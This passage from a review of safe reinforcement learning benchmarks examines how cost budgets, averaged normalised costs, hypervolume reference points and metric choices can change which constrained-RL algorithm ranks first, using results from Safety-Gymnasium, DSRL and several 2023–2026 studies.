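RCDT exceeded the budget on five tasks and CDT on eleven. RCDT's flexibility did not noticeably reduce its return. TraC, which trained a separate model for each budget, had lower average returns in all three groups, though its costs were also lower.

These figures average over the three budgets, so they do not show how closely the policy follows each one. A policy that ignored the requested budget and always had a cost of 30 would exceed a budget of 20, but its average ratio of cost to budget over budgets of 20, 40 and 80 would be only 0.88. Readers need the measured cost at each budget to check whether the policy responds to the budget it is given.

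The model can also fail when the designer requests something rare in its data. Bai and colleagues prove a bound, for an idealised version of CDT, on the gap between the requested and actual results. It is proportional to

ε(1/α + 2)H²,

where ε measures how random the environment is, H is the episode length and α is the smallest probability, over starting states, that a recorded episode has exactly the requested return and cost. Reducing α from 10% to 1% makes the bound 8.5 times as large. Asking for a high return at a low cost is therefore unreliable if few recorded episodes achieved both. As stated, the cost part of the theorem limits only how far the cost can fall below the request, while a designer mainly needs to know how far it can rise above it.

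### Dents in the frontier

A sweep of fixed weights can miss useful policies. Suppose training finds a steady policy with a cost of 30 and a return of 13 instead of the moderate policy. Neither the cautious policy (cost 10, return 10) nor the fast one (cost 50, return 20) dominates it, and it has the highest return of the three within a cost budget of 30. But no weight gives it the highest weighted score. With a weight of 0.25, the cautious and fast policies both score 7.5 and the steady one scores 5.5. The fast policy scores highest with a lower weight, and the cautious one scores highest with a higher weight.

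On a graph of return against cost, a straight line from the cautious policy to the fast one passes through a return of 15 at a cost of 30. The steady policy is below this line, in a dent in the frontier. Policies with equal weighted scores also lie on a straight line. Maximising the score means moving that line upwards until it touches the last available point, which is never inside a dent. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to find extreme solutions and are therefore problematic when the shape of the frontier is unknown.

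Setting a budget avoids the problem, since a search for the highest return at a cost of at most 30 would choose the steady policy. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) notes that varying such limits can recover points in dents, but takes more computation. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes another option, Chebyshev scalarisation. It measures how far each policy is from an ideal point on cost and on return, multiplies each distance by a weight, and uses the larger result as the policy's score, so the policy with the lowest score is best. If the ideal is a cost of 10 and a return of 20, and return has four times the weight of cost, the steady policy scores lowest, with 28, while the cautious and fast policies both score 40.

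A designer can also fill the dent by randomising. Suppose that a coin toss before each episode chooses between the cautious and fast policies. The average cost is 30 and the average return is 15, so the mixture has the same average cost as the steady policy and a higher return. If every episode costs exactly its policy's average, the results are:

| Policy | Average return | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth | Episodes costing over 30 |
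|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 13 | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| Coin toss | 15 | 30 | 50 | 50% |

The mixture has a higher average return, but half of its episodes exceed the budget. Its worst episodes incur as much cost as those of the fast policy, and they happen half as often.

If the designer accepts such mixtures, the true frontier of average cost and return never curves inward, because choosing between two policies with a biased coin can reach any point on the line between them. This agrees with a theoretical result cited by Girstl and colleagues that constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap, so the best return within a budget equals the optimum of the Lagrangian problem. But several policies may tie at the correct multiplier, as in the two-region problem described earlier, and the multiplier doesn't determine how often the agent should use each one.

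### Hypervolume

When each algorithm produces a set of policies, researchers often summarise the set by its hypervolume, where larger is better. For cost and return, this is the area that the policies dominate, bounded by a reference point with high cost and low return.

Take a reference point with a cost of 100 and a return of 0. Algorithm X produces the cautious policy, at (10, 10), and the fast policy, at (50, 20), where the first number is the cost. The cautious policy covers a rectangle of 90 × 10 = 900, and the fast one covers 50 × 20 = 1,000. They overlap in an area of 50 × 10 = 500, so X has a hypervolume of

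900 + 1,000 − 500 = 1,400.

Algorithm Y produces only the moderate policy, at (25, 18), with an area of 75 × 18 = 1,350, so X scores higher. But with a cost budget of 25, Y achieves a return of 18 and X only 10, because X's fast policy is over budget.

*The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey, explains that measures such as hypervolume help to compare sets of solutions when nobody has stated a preference between the objectives. They give higher scores to sets that are close to the true frontier and well spread along it. A cost budget is a strong preference, so a designer who has one gains little from a score that includes the region where cost far exceeds the budget.

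Hypervolume does have a useful guarantee. According to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), if one set dominates another, it always has the larger hypervolume. When neither set dominates, the reference point can decide the winner. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which one set leads by 44 to 40 and, after a small change in the reference point, trails by 48 to 49. The same happens with X and Y:

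| Reference cost | Reference return | Hypervolume of X | Hypervolume of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 300 | 270 |
| 60 | 0 | 600 | 630 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,350 |
| 54 | 9 | 84 | 261 |

In the first row, X's fast policy is outside the reference region and contributes nothing. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst values among all non-dominated policies. The last row uses this rule, and Y scores three times as high as X. Using the budget as the reference cost would not help, because a policy whose cost equals the budget would cover no area.

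Adding a policy to a set can never reduce the set's hypervolume, so an algorithm tested at more settings has an advantage. A fair comparison needs the same number of settings for each algorithm, and readers need the reference point and each policy's cost and return as well as the hypervolume.

### Is one budget enough?

Ray and colleagues argue that safety has a saturation point. If so, reporting results at one cost budget is enough, because a designer whose system is safe enough at a cost of 25 has no use for the rest of the cost-return frontier.

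The opposing view is that a single cost-return point cannot characterise an algorithm, because different users need different budgets. An algorithm that performs best at a cost budget of 25 may do badly at 5. Tomilin and colleagues contrast autonomous driving, where unpredictable pedestrians can make perfect safety unattainable, with nuclear reactor control, which allows no margin for error. Bai and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually vary across the places where a policy is used.

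The disagreement is partly about what a score is for. Someone choosing a policy for a machine with a known limit, such as the number of minutes a motor can overheat before it fails, needs the best return within that limit and evidence that the policy stays within it. Policies that exceed the limit are irrelevant, and the money for training them would be better spent on running more seeds at that limit.

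A benchmark paper usually claims that one algorithm is better than another overall. The usual cost budget of 25 does not come from a known threshold of harm, so a win at that budget is weak evidence. Results at several budgets are much stronger evidence, especially if one algorithm has the higher return at all of them. If the cost-return frontiers cross, each algorithm is better over part of the range of budgets.

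A frontier is also useful before anyone has chosen a budget. In the opening example, a designer considering a budget of 50 could see from the frontier that halving the cost would reduce the return by only a tenth, which a single result at 50 would not show. Once the designer has chosen a budget, they can draw a vertical line at that cost on the same graph, and the best feasible policy is the highest point on or to the left of the line.

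### Frontiers of average cost

A frontier usually plots average cost, so, like a single average, it cannot distinguish a moderate cost in every episode from rare disasters.

*SHAPO* (2026) reports both the cost-return frontier and how cost varies between episodes. It applies a modification to four existing algorithms and plots return against cost rate on two navigation tasks, where the modified versions extended the frontier in every setting. It shows the variation in cost on two walking robots. The original and modified algorithms both reduced average cost, so a graph of averages would not show that only the modified ones consistently reduced the highest costs, measured at the 95th percentile for one robot and the 80th for the other.

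Researchers can also plot the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes instead of the average cost of all episodes. In the coin-toss example, this raises the mixture's cost from 30 to 50. The fast policy then dominates the mixture, because it has the same cost and a higher return (20). The steady policy's cost stays at 30, so it is the best of the four for a designer who wants the worst tenth of episodes to cost at most 30 on average. A sweep of fixed weights would never have produced the steady policy.

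## Can the choice of budget or metric reverse a ranking?

Suppose a designer has to choose one of three policies:

| Policy | Cost | Average cost | Average cost of worst 5% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 in every episode | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| B | 0 in 95% of episodes, 400 in 5% | 20 | 400 | 26 |
| C | 30 in every episode | 30 | 30 | 28 |

With a budget of 25 for average cost, A and B qualify, and B wins because it has the higher return. With a budget of 35, C also qualifies and wins. If the budget of 25 applies to the worst 5% of episodes, only A qualifies.

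Changing the budget alone cannot make every policy win. When cost is averaged over all episodes, B has a lower cost and a higher return than A, so A cannot win at any budget. B wins at budgets from 20 to just under 30, and C wins from 30 upwards. When cost is measured on the worst 5% of episodes, C has a lower cost and a higher return than B, so B cannot win. A wins at budgets from 24 to just under 30, and C wins from 30 upwards.

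Other choices of metric can also change the ranking. In Safety Gym, TRPO-Lagrangian beat PPO-Lagrangian on final cost but not on cost rate. WCSAC had a worse EMCC than CPO but a safer final policy. Moving the reference point of a hypervolume can also change which set of policies scores higher.

### Eight tasks at two budgets

Spoor and colleagues measured how much the budget affects a comparison of real algorithms. The March 2026 version of their study covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four of them, the Point robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, a simulated robot has to run under a speed limit. Every agent learns with PPO, and the algorithms differ only in how they set the multiplier:

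- The fixed method keeps one multiplier throughout training. Spoor and colleagues chose it for each budget from their sweep of 25 fixed values.
- Gradient ascent is the standard Lagrangian update.
- PID control is Stooke and colleagues' more responsive update.

They trained each method at two budgets per task, 10 and 25 for the Point robot and 25 and 400 for the running robots. With ten seeds for everything, the study needed

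8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 training runs,

which took about 57,000 hours of processor-core time.

The sweep of fixed multipliers produced an approximate Pareto frontier for each task. Its slope, dR/dC, is the extra return from allowing one more unit of cost. If the slope is 0.5, tightening the budget by 10 loses about 5 units of return. Spoor and colleagues call a budget restrictive if the slope there is steep.

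The frontier's slope can change within a task. On the circling task, Spoor and colleagues found a steep frontier below a cost of about 20 and a much flatter one above it. On the button task, the slope was roughly constant. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the frontier was steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. How demanding a budget of 25 is therefore depends on the task. They also point out that a steep slope does not mean the task is hard to learn.

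### Which method wins?

The table shows the method with the highest average return among those whose average cost met the budget. The last column lists the budgets that Spoor and colleagues recommend for future tests. They chose these budgets to cover both steep and flat parts of each frontier.

| Task | Budgets tested | Winner at tighter budget | Winner at looser budget | Recommended budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
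| Point, circling | 10, 25 | Fixed | PID | 20, 150 |
| Point, reaching goals | 10, 25 | Gradient ascent | None feasible | 15, 40 |
| Point, pressing buttons | 10, 25 | Gradient ascent | PID | 50, 150 |
| Point, pushing a box | 10, 25 | Gradient ascent | PID | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 25, 400 | Gradient ascent | PID | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | 25, 400 | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 25, 400 | PID | Fixed | 5, 400 |
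| Ant | 25, 400 | PID | Gradient ascent | 5, 400 |

The winner changes between the two budgets on six of the eight tasks and stays the same only on Walker2d. On the goal task, no method met the budget of 25. The fixed multiplier and gradient ascent exceeded it by about 2%, with costs of 25.48 and 25.52, while PID control had a cost of 30.84.

The budget also affects which method wins more tasks. With a budget of 25 on all eight tasks, PID control would win five and gradient ascent two. With a budget of 10 for the Point robot and 25 for the running robots, gradient ascent would win five and PID control two.

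The usual budget, 25, is not among those the study recommends. Only five of the 16 combinations of task and budget it tested are on the recommended list, so it does not show which method would rank first at most of the budgets it recommends.

### How certain are the reversals?

Results varied widely between seeds. On Hopper with a budget of 400, PID control beat gradient ascent with a return of 1,713 against 1,683, but the standard deviations were 160 and 141. With a budget of 25, PID control exceeded the budget with an average cost of 26.56, but the standard deviation was 15.69. Ten new seeds could easily change either result.

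The other reversals have the same weakness. On each of the six tasks, at least one of the two wins depends on a difference in return or cost of about one standard error or less. The study shows that published rankings can change with the budget, but it is weaker evidence that the best method really changes on any particular task.

The Ant results show how noisy such comparisons can be. In principle, a looser budget cannot reduce the best feasible return, because every policy that meets the tighter budget also meets the looser one. But the highest return among feasible methods fell from 3,332 at a budget of 25 to 2,727 at 400. The PID policies trained for the tighter budget would have beaten every feasible method trained for the looser one.

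Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting of PID control, which may have put the method at a disadvantage. Under their formulas, a cost 10 above the budget adds 0.35 to the multiplier at each gradient-ascent update, but only 0.001 per update through PID's integral term, which accumulates past violations. They also switched off the derivative term. On the goal task, lowering the budget from 25 to 10 reduced PID control's average cost only from 30.84 to 27.47. A larger step size might have reduced it further.

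The fixed multiplier did not always match its budget well either. On the circling task, its average cost was only 4.75 against a budget of 25. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to smoothing their curves. Their main results all come from PPO, and preliminary runs with SAC produced differently shaped frontiers, so the recommended budgets may not suit other algorithms as well.

### Averaging over several budgets

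Testing at several budgets reduces the influence of any one of them, but researchers still have to combine the results. This problem arises in offline safe learning, which trains a policy on recorded episodes without letting the agent act in the environment. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a widely used benchmark with recorded data for 38 tasks.

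DSRL's normalised cost is

(C + ε)/(d + ε),

where C is the policy's average episodic cost, d is the budget and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Liu and colleagues train each algorithm for three budgets, with three seeds and 20 test episodes for each, and average the results. The budgets are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two groups. An average of at most 1 counts as safe.

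Averaging allows a low score at one budget to offset a violation at another, as it did for the policy described earlier that always costs 30. The table compares that policy with two other invented agents, with ε ignored:

| Agent | Cost at budget 20 | Cost at budget 40 | Cost at budget 80 | Normalised cost | Budgets met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the budget | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.875 | 2 of 3 |
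| Uses most of the looser budgets | 30 | 36 | 72 | 1.10 | 2 of 3 |
| Slightly exceeds every budget | 21 | 42 | 84 | 1.05 | 0 of 3 |

The agent whose cost is always 30 counts as safe. The other agent exceeds the tightest budget by the same amount, but it counts as unsafe because it also uses most of the looser budgets, which the designer explicitly allowed. Incurring that extra cost would probably have earned it more return.

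For an agent with the same cost c at every budget, the average is

c × (1/20 + 1/40 + 1/80)/3 ≈ c/34.3.

The effective budget for such an agent is therefore about 34, not 20. One example is behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions without using the budget. On the easier Point goal task, it had a normalised cost of 0.95 and counted as safe. If its cost was the same in all three tests, that cost was about 33, which is 63% over the budget of 20.

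Liu and colleagues average over budgets to measure how well an algorithm adapts to different safety requirements, but the cost at each budget is better evidence of that.

### Stricter budgets for offline learning

Some later papers use a single, much tighter budget. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 10 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the rest, to imitate safety-critical applications. Keswani and colleagues (2026) use the same budgets.

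FISOR, the algorithm Zheng and colleagues introduce, is designed to avoid all violations. It estimates from the recorded data whether a state is feasible, meaning that some policy could avoid every future violation from there. In feasible states, it optimizes for reward using only actions that it predicts will keep the agent safe. In other states, it minimizes future violations.

Zheng and colleagues also tested several algorithms from the DSRL study. CDT is the sequence model described earlier that takes a cost target as input. BCQ-Lag adds a multiplier to an offline learning algorithm, CPQ treats actions that are missing from the data as unsafe, and COptiDICE reweights the recorded data to satisfy the cost limit. The table compares their results on the eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks and nine MetaDrive driving tasks. Cost is a multiple of the budget:

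| Tasks | Algorithm | Cost, DSRL budgets | Cost, budget of 5 | Return, DSRL budgets | Return, budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | Behaviour cloning | 3.36 | 10.58 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Bullet | CDT | 1.04 | 2.09 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Bullet | BCQ-Lag | 3.11 | 10.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Bullet | CPQ | 1.12 | 5.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Bullet | COptiDICE | 2.55 | 7.64 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MetaDrive | Behaviour cloning | 2.06 | 3.21 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
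| MetaDrive | CDT | 0.80 | 1.45 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| MetaDrive | BCQ-Lag | 2.05 | 7.48 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| MetaDrive | CPQ | 0.06 | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| MetaDrive | COptiDICE | 2.77 | 10.26 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On the driving tasks, the tighter budget changes which algorithm ranks first. With the DSRL budgets, CDT has the highest return of the algorithms that are safe on average. With a budget of 5, CDT is unsafe and CPQ is the only one of these five that is safe. But CPQ's return is below zero, meaning it earned less than the worst recorded episode, so it would be of no use to a designer.

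Ranking the algorithms by cost alone gives nearly the same order under both sets of budgets. Most of the change comes from the pass mark and from dividing cost by a smaller budget. An agent with the same cost at every budget would have a normalized cost 3.4 times as high at a budget of 5 as its DSRL average over budgets of 10, 20 and 40. On the Bullet tasks, the normalized costs of BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE rose by factors of 3.4 and 3.0, so there is little sign that they became safer under the tighter budget. CDT's normalized cost only doubled, which suggests that it did reduce its cost, though not by enough.

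These figures come from separate experiments, so the budget may not explain every difference. Behaviour cloning is a useful check because it ignores the budget. Its score rose by a factor of 3.1 on the Bullet tasks, close to the expected 3.4, but by only 1.6 on the driving tasks, so something other than the budget must have differed there. Bai and colleagues also measured a normalised cost of 0.77 for CDT on the Bullet tasks, compared with 1.04 in the DSRL study, which adds to the uncertainty.

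### Does a strict budget favour FISOR?

FISOR met the tight budget on all 26 tasks in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, and no other algorithm did. Looser budgets would change some of its wins over CDT. On five Bullet tasks, CDT counts as safe under the DSRL budgets. FISOR does not take a budget as input, so its results should be the same whatever the budget:

| Task | CDT, return with DSRL budgets | CDT, cost ÷ budget of 5 | FISOR, return |
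|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 0.72 | 1.88 | 0.45 |
| Car, running | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Drone, running | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Car, circling | 0.75 | 2.19 | 0.40 |
| Drone, circling | 0.63 | 1.29 | 0.48 |

CDT has a higher return than FISOR on all five tasks under the DSRL rule. With a budget of 5, CDT is unsafe on four of them, so FISOR ranks above it on those four. Tightening the budget favors an algorithm built to avoid all violations over one that can use a larger allowance, and loosening it has the opposite effect.

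Zheng and colleagues argue that allowing some violations on average is unacceptable when safety is critical. They tested three budgets on three tasks and found that most algorithms with average-cost constraints were highly sensitive to the choice of budget. In some cases, setting a lower budget led to a higher cost. These results support their claim that such algorithms are hard to tune, but they don't show that 5 is the right budget for every application.

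FISOR is also designed to meet a stricter requirement than the one it is scored on, because it is meant never to break the safety rule. On the easier car goal task, it passed with a normalised cost of 0.83, or 8.3 per episode, despite breaking the rule regularly. If passing required an average cost of zero, FISOR would pass on only seven of the 26 tasks, going by the rounded results. Keswani and colleagues' algorithm also aims to avoid violations in every state, but they acknowledge that their tables report average episodic cost.

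On the tasks both papers cover, their paper's averages for the older algorithms match those of Zheng and colleagues to two decimal places. The averages appear to come from the same experiments, so their paper does not independently confirm the results for those algorithms.

### One budget for every task?

Using the same budget for every task in a benchmark would prevent authors from choosing a favourable one for each. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue against this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* because they think a single budget tends to be too loose to matter on easy tasks and too tight to meet on hard ones.

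Their algorithm, PbCRL, learns a cost function from comparisons of which of two episodes is safer. In the robot experiments, a program makes these comparisons using the true cost. PPO-Lagrangian, which receives the true cost directly, shows what is possible with full information. In the main experiment, the budgets are 5 for three running robots, 20 for reaching goals, 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing buttons. A further test uses 20 for every task. These are the results for the two tasks where this was a tighter budget:

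| Task | Budget | PPO-Lagrangian, return | PPO-Lagrangian, cost | PbCRL, return | PbCRL, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box | 35 | 4.77 | 36.17 | 3.20 | 34.86 |
| Pushing a box | 20 | 1.81 | 19.82 | 1.77 | 20.66 |
| Pressing buttons | 40 | 8.96 | 38.25 | 8.73 | 37.51 |
| Pressing buttons | 20 | 2.62 | 18.50 | 1.78 | 19.10 |

PPO-Lagrangian's return fell by 62% on the pushing task and 71% on the button task. Li and colleagues describe the returns as near zero and conclude that the uniform budget made the algorithms indistinguishable.

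The results only partly support this conclusion. On the button task, PbCRL earned 97% of PPO-Lagrangian's return with a budget of 40 but only 68% with a budget of 20. The tighter budget widened the gap, but Li and colleagues don't report the spread between seeds for this test, so the gap could be due to chance. On the pushing task, the ranking under a strict pass mark reverses between budgets. PbCRL passes and PPO-Lagrangian narrowly fails with a budget of 35, while the opposite happens with a budget of 20.

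The fall on the button task also looks more like a steady trade-off than a sudden collapse. Between the two budgets, PPO-Lagrangian lost about 0.32 of return for each unit reduction in cost. In Spoor and colleagues' experiment, where the frontier for this task had a roughly constant slope, gradient ascent lost about 0.27 per unit between budgets of 25 and 10.

Li and colleagues have a stronger case on the running robots. With the budget quadrupled to 20, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose by only 7% on HalfCheetah, 1% on Walker2d and 6% on Humanoid, even though the agents used the extra allowance and their costs rose to about 20. A budget that severely limits return on one task can therefore have almost no effect on another.

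Raw slopes are hard to compare between tasks because returns are on different scales. HalfCheetah gained about 11.5 units of return for each extra unit of cost, while the box-pushing robot gained about 0.18. HalfCheetah's frontier is 64 times as steep, but its returns are in the thousands. As a share of the return at the looser budget, each extra unit of cost added 0.4% on HalfCheetah and 3.8% on the pushing task, so by this measure the pushing budget was about nine times as restrictive. Spoor and colleagues describe their speed-limit tasks as more restrictive because the slopes are steeper, but they also note that the scales of return and cost differ. Dividing each slope by a reference return would make the comparison more meaningful.

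### Who should choose the budget?

Task-specific budgets make a benchmark more informative, but they give authors more opportunities to find a favourable result. Suppose two algorithms are equally good and each has a 50% chance of winning at any budget. If an author tries two budgets on each of eight tasks and reports the more favourable result for each task, the author's algorithm will win six tasks on average instead of four, provided the results are independent. Results at similar budgets are usually related, so the real advantage would be smaller.

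This can happen without any intention to mislead. An author may reject one budget because every algorithm fails and another because the constraint seems too easy, and both judgements depend on results the author has already seen. Li and colleagues say that their budgets increase with task difficulty, but give no formula that another researcher could use to obtain the budgets of 35 for pushing and 40 for pressing buttons.

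The budget used in training can also differ from the one used for scoring. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit, because Lagrangian methods often end slightly above or below their target. On the goal task, two methods exceeded the budget of 25 by 2%, and training them with a budget of 23 might have kept them within it. A stricter training limit is sensible for a designer who wants a safe policy, but a comparison is fair only if every algorithm has the same opportunity to use one.

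The choice of tasks can also change the size of a lead. Keswani and colleagues omit the two car-pushing tasks that Zheng and colleagues used and add speed-limit tasks for Hopper and Walker2d. On the seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks that both papers include, the new algorithm's average return is 0.39 and FISOR's is 0.33. Adding the two new tasks raises the new algorithm's average to 0.47 and leaves FISOR's at 0.33, which more than doubles the lead.

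When a known limit exists, it should determine the budget even if most algorithms fail to meet it. For benchmarks without such a limit, researchers can limit their discretion by fixing the budgets before training. They could use a published list, such as the one by Spoor and colleagues, or a formula based on the cost of an agent trained without constraints. For example, budgets set at 25% and 50% of that agent's cost would be 25 and 50 on a task where its cost is 100, and 150 and 300 on a task where its cost is 600. The formula adapts the budgets to each task without letting researchers choose them after seeing the results. However, these budgets have no connection to actual harm, and everyone would need to use the same reference agent to get the same budgets.
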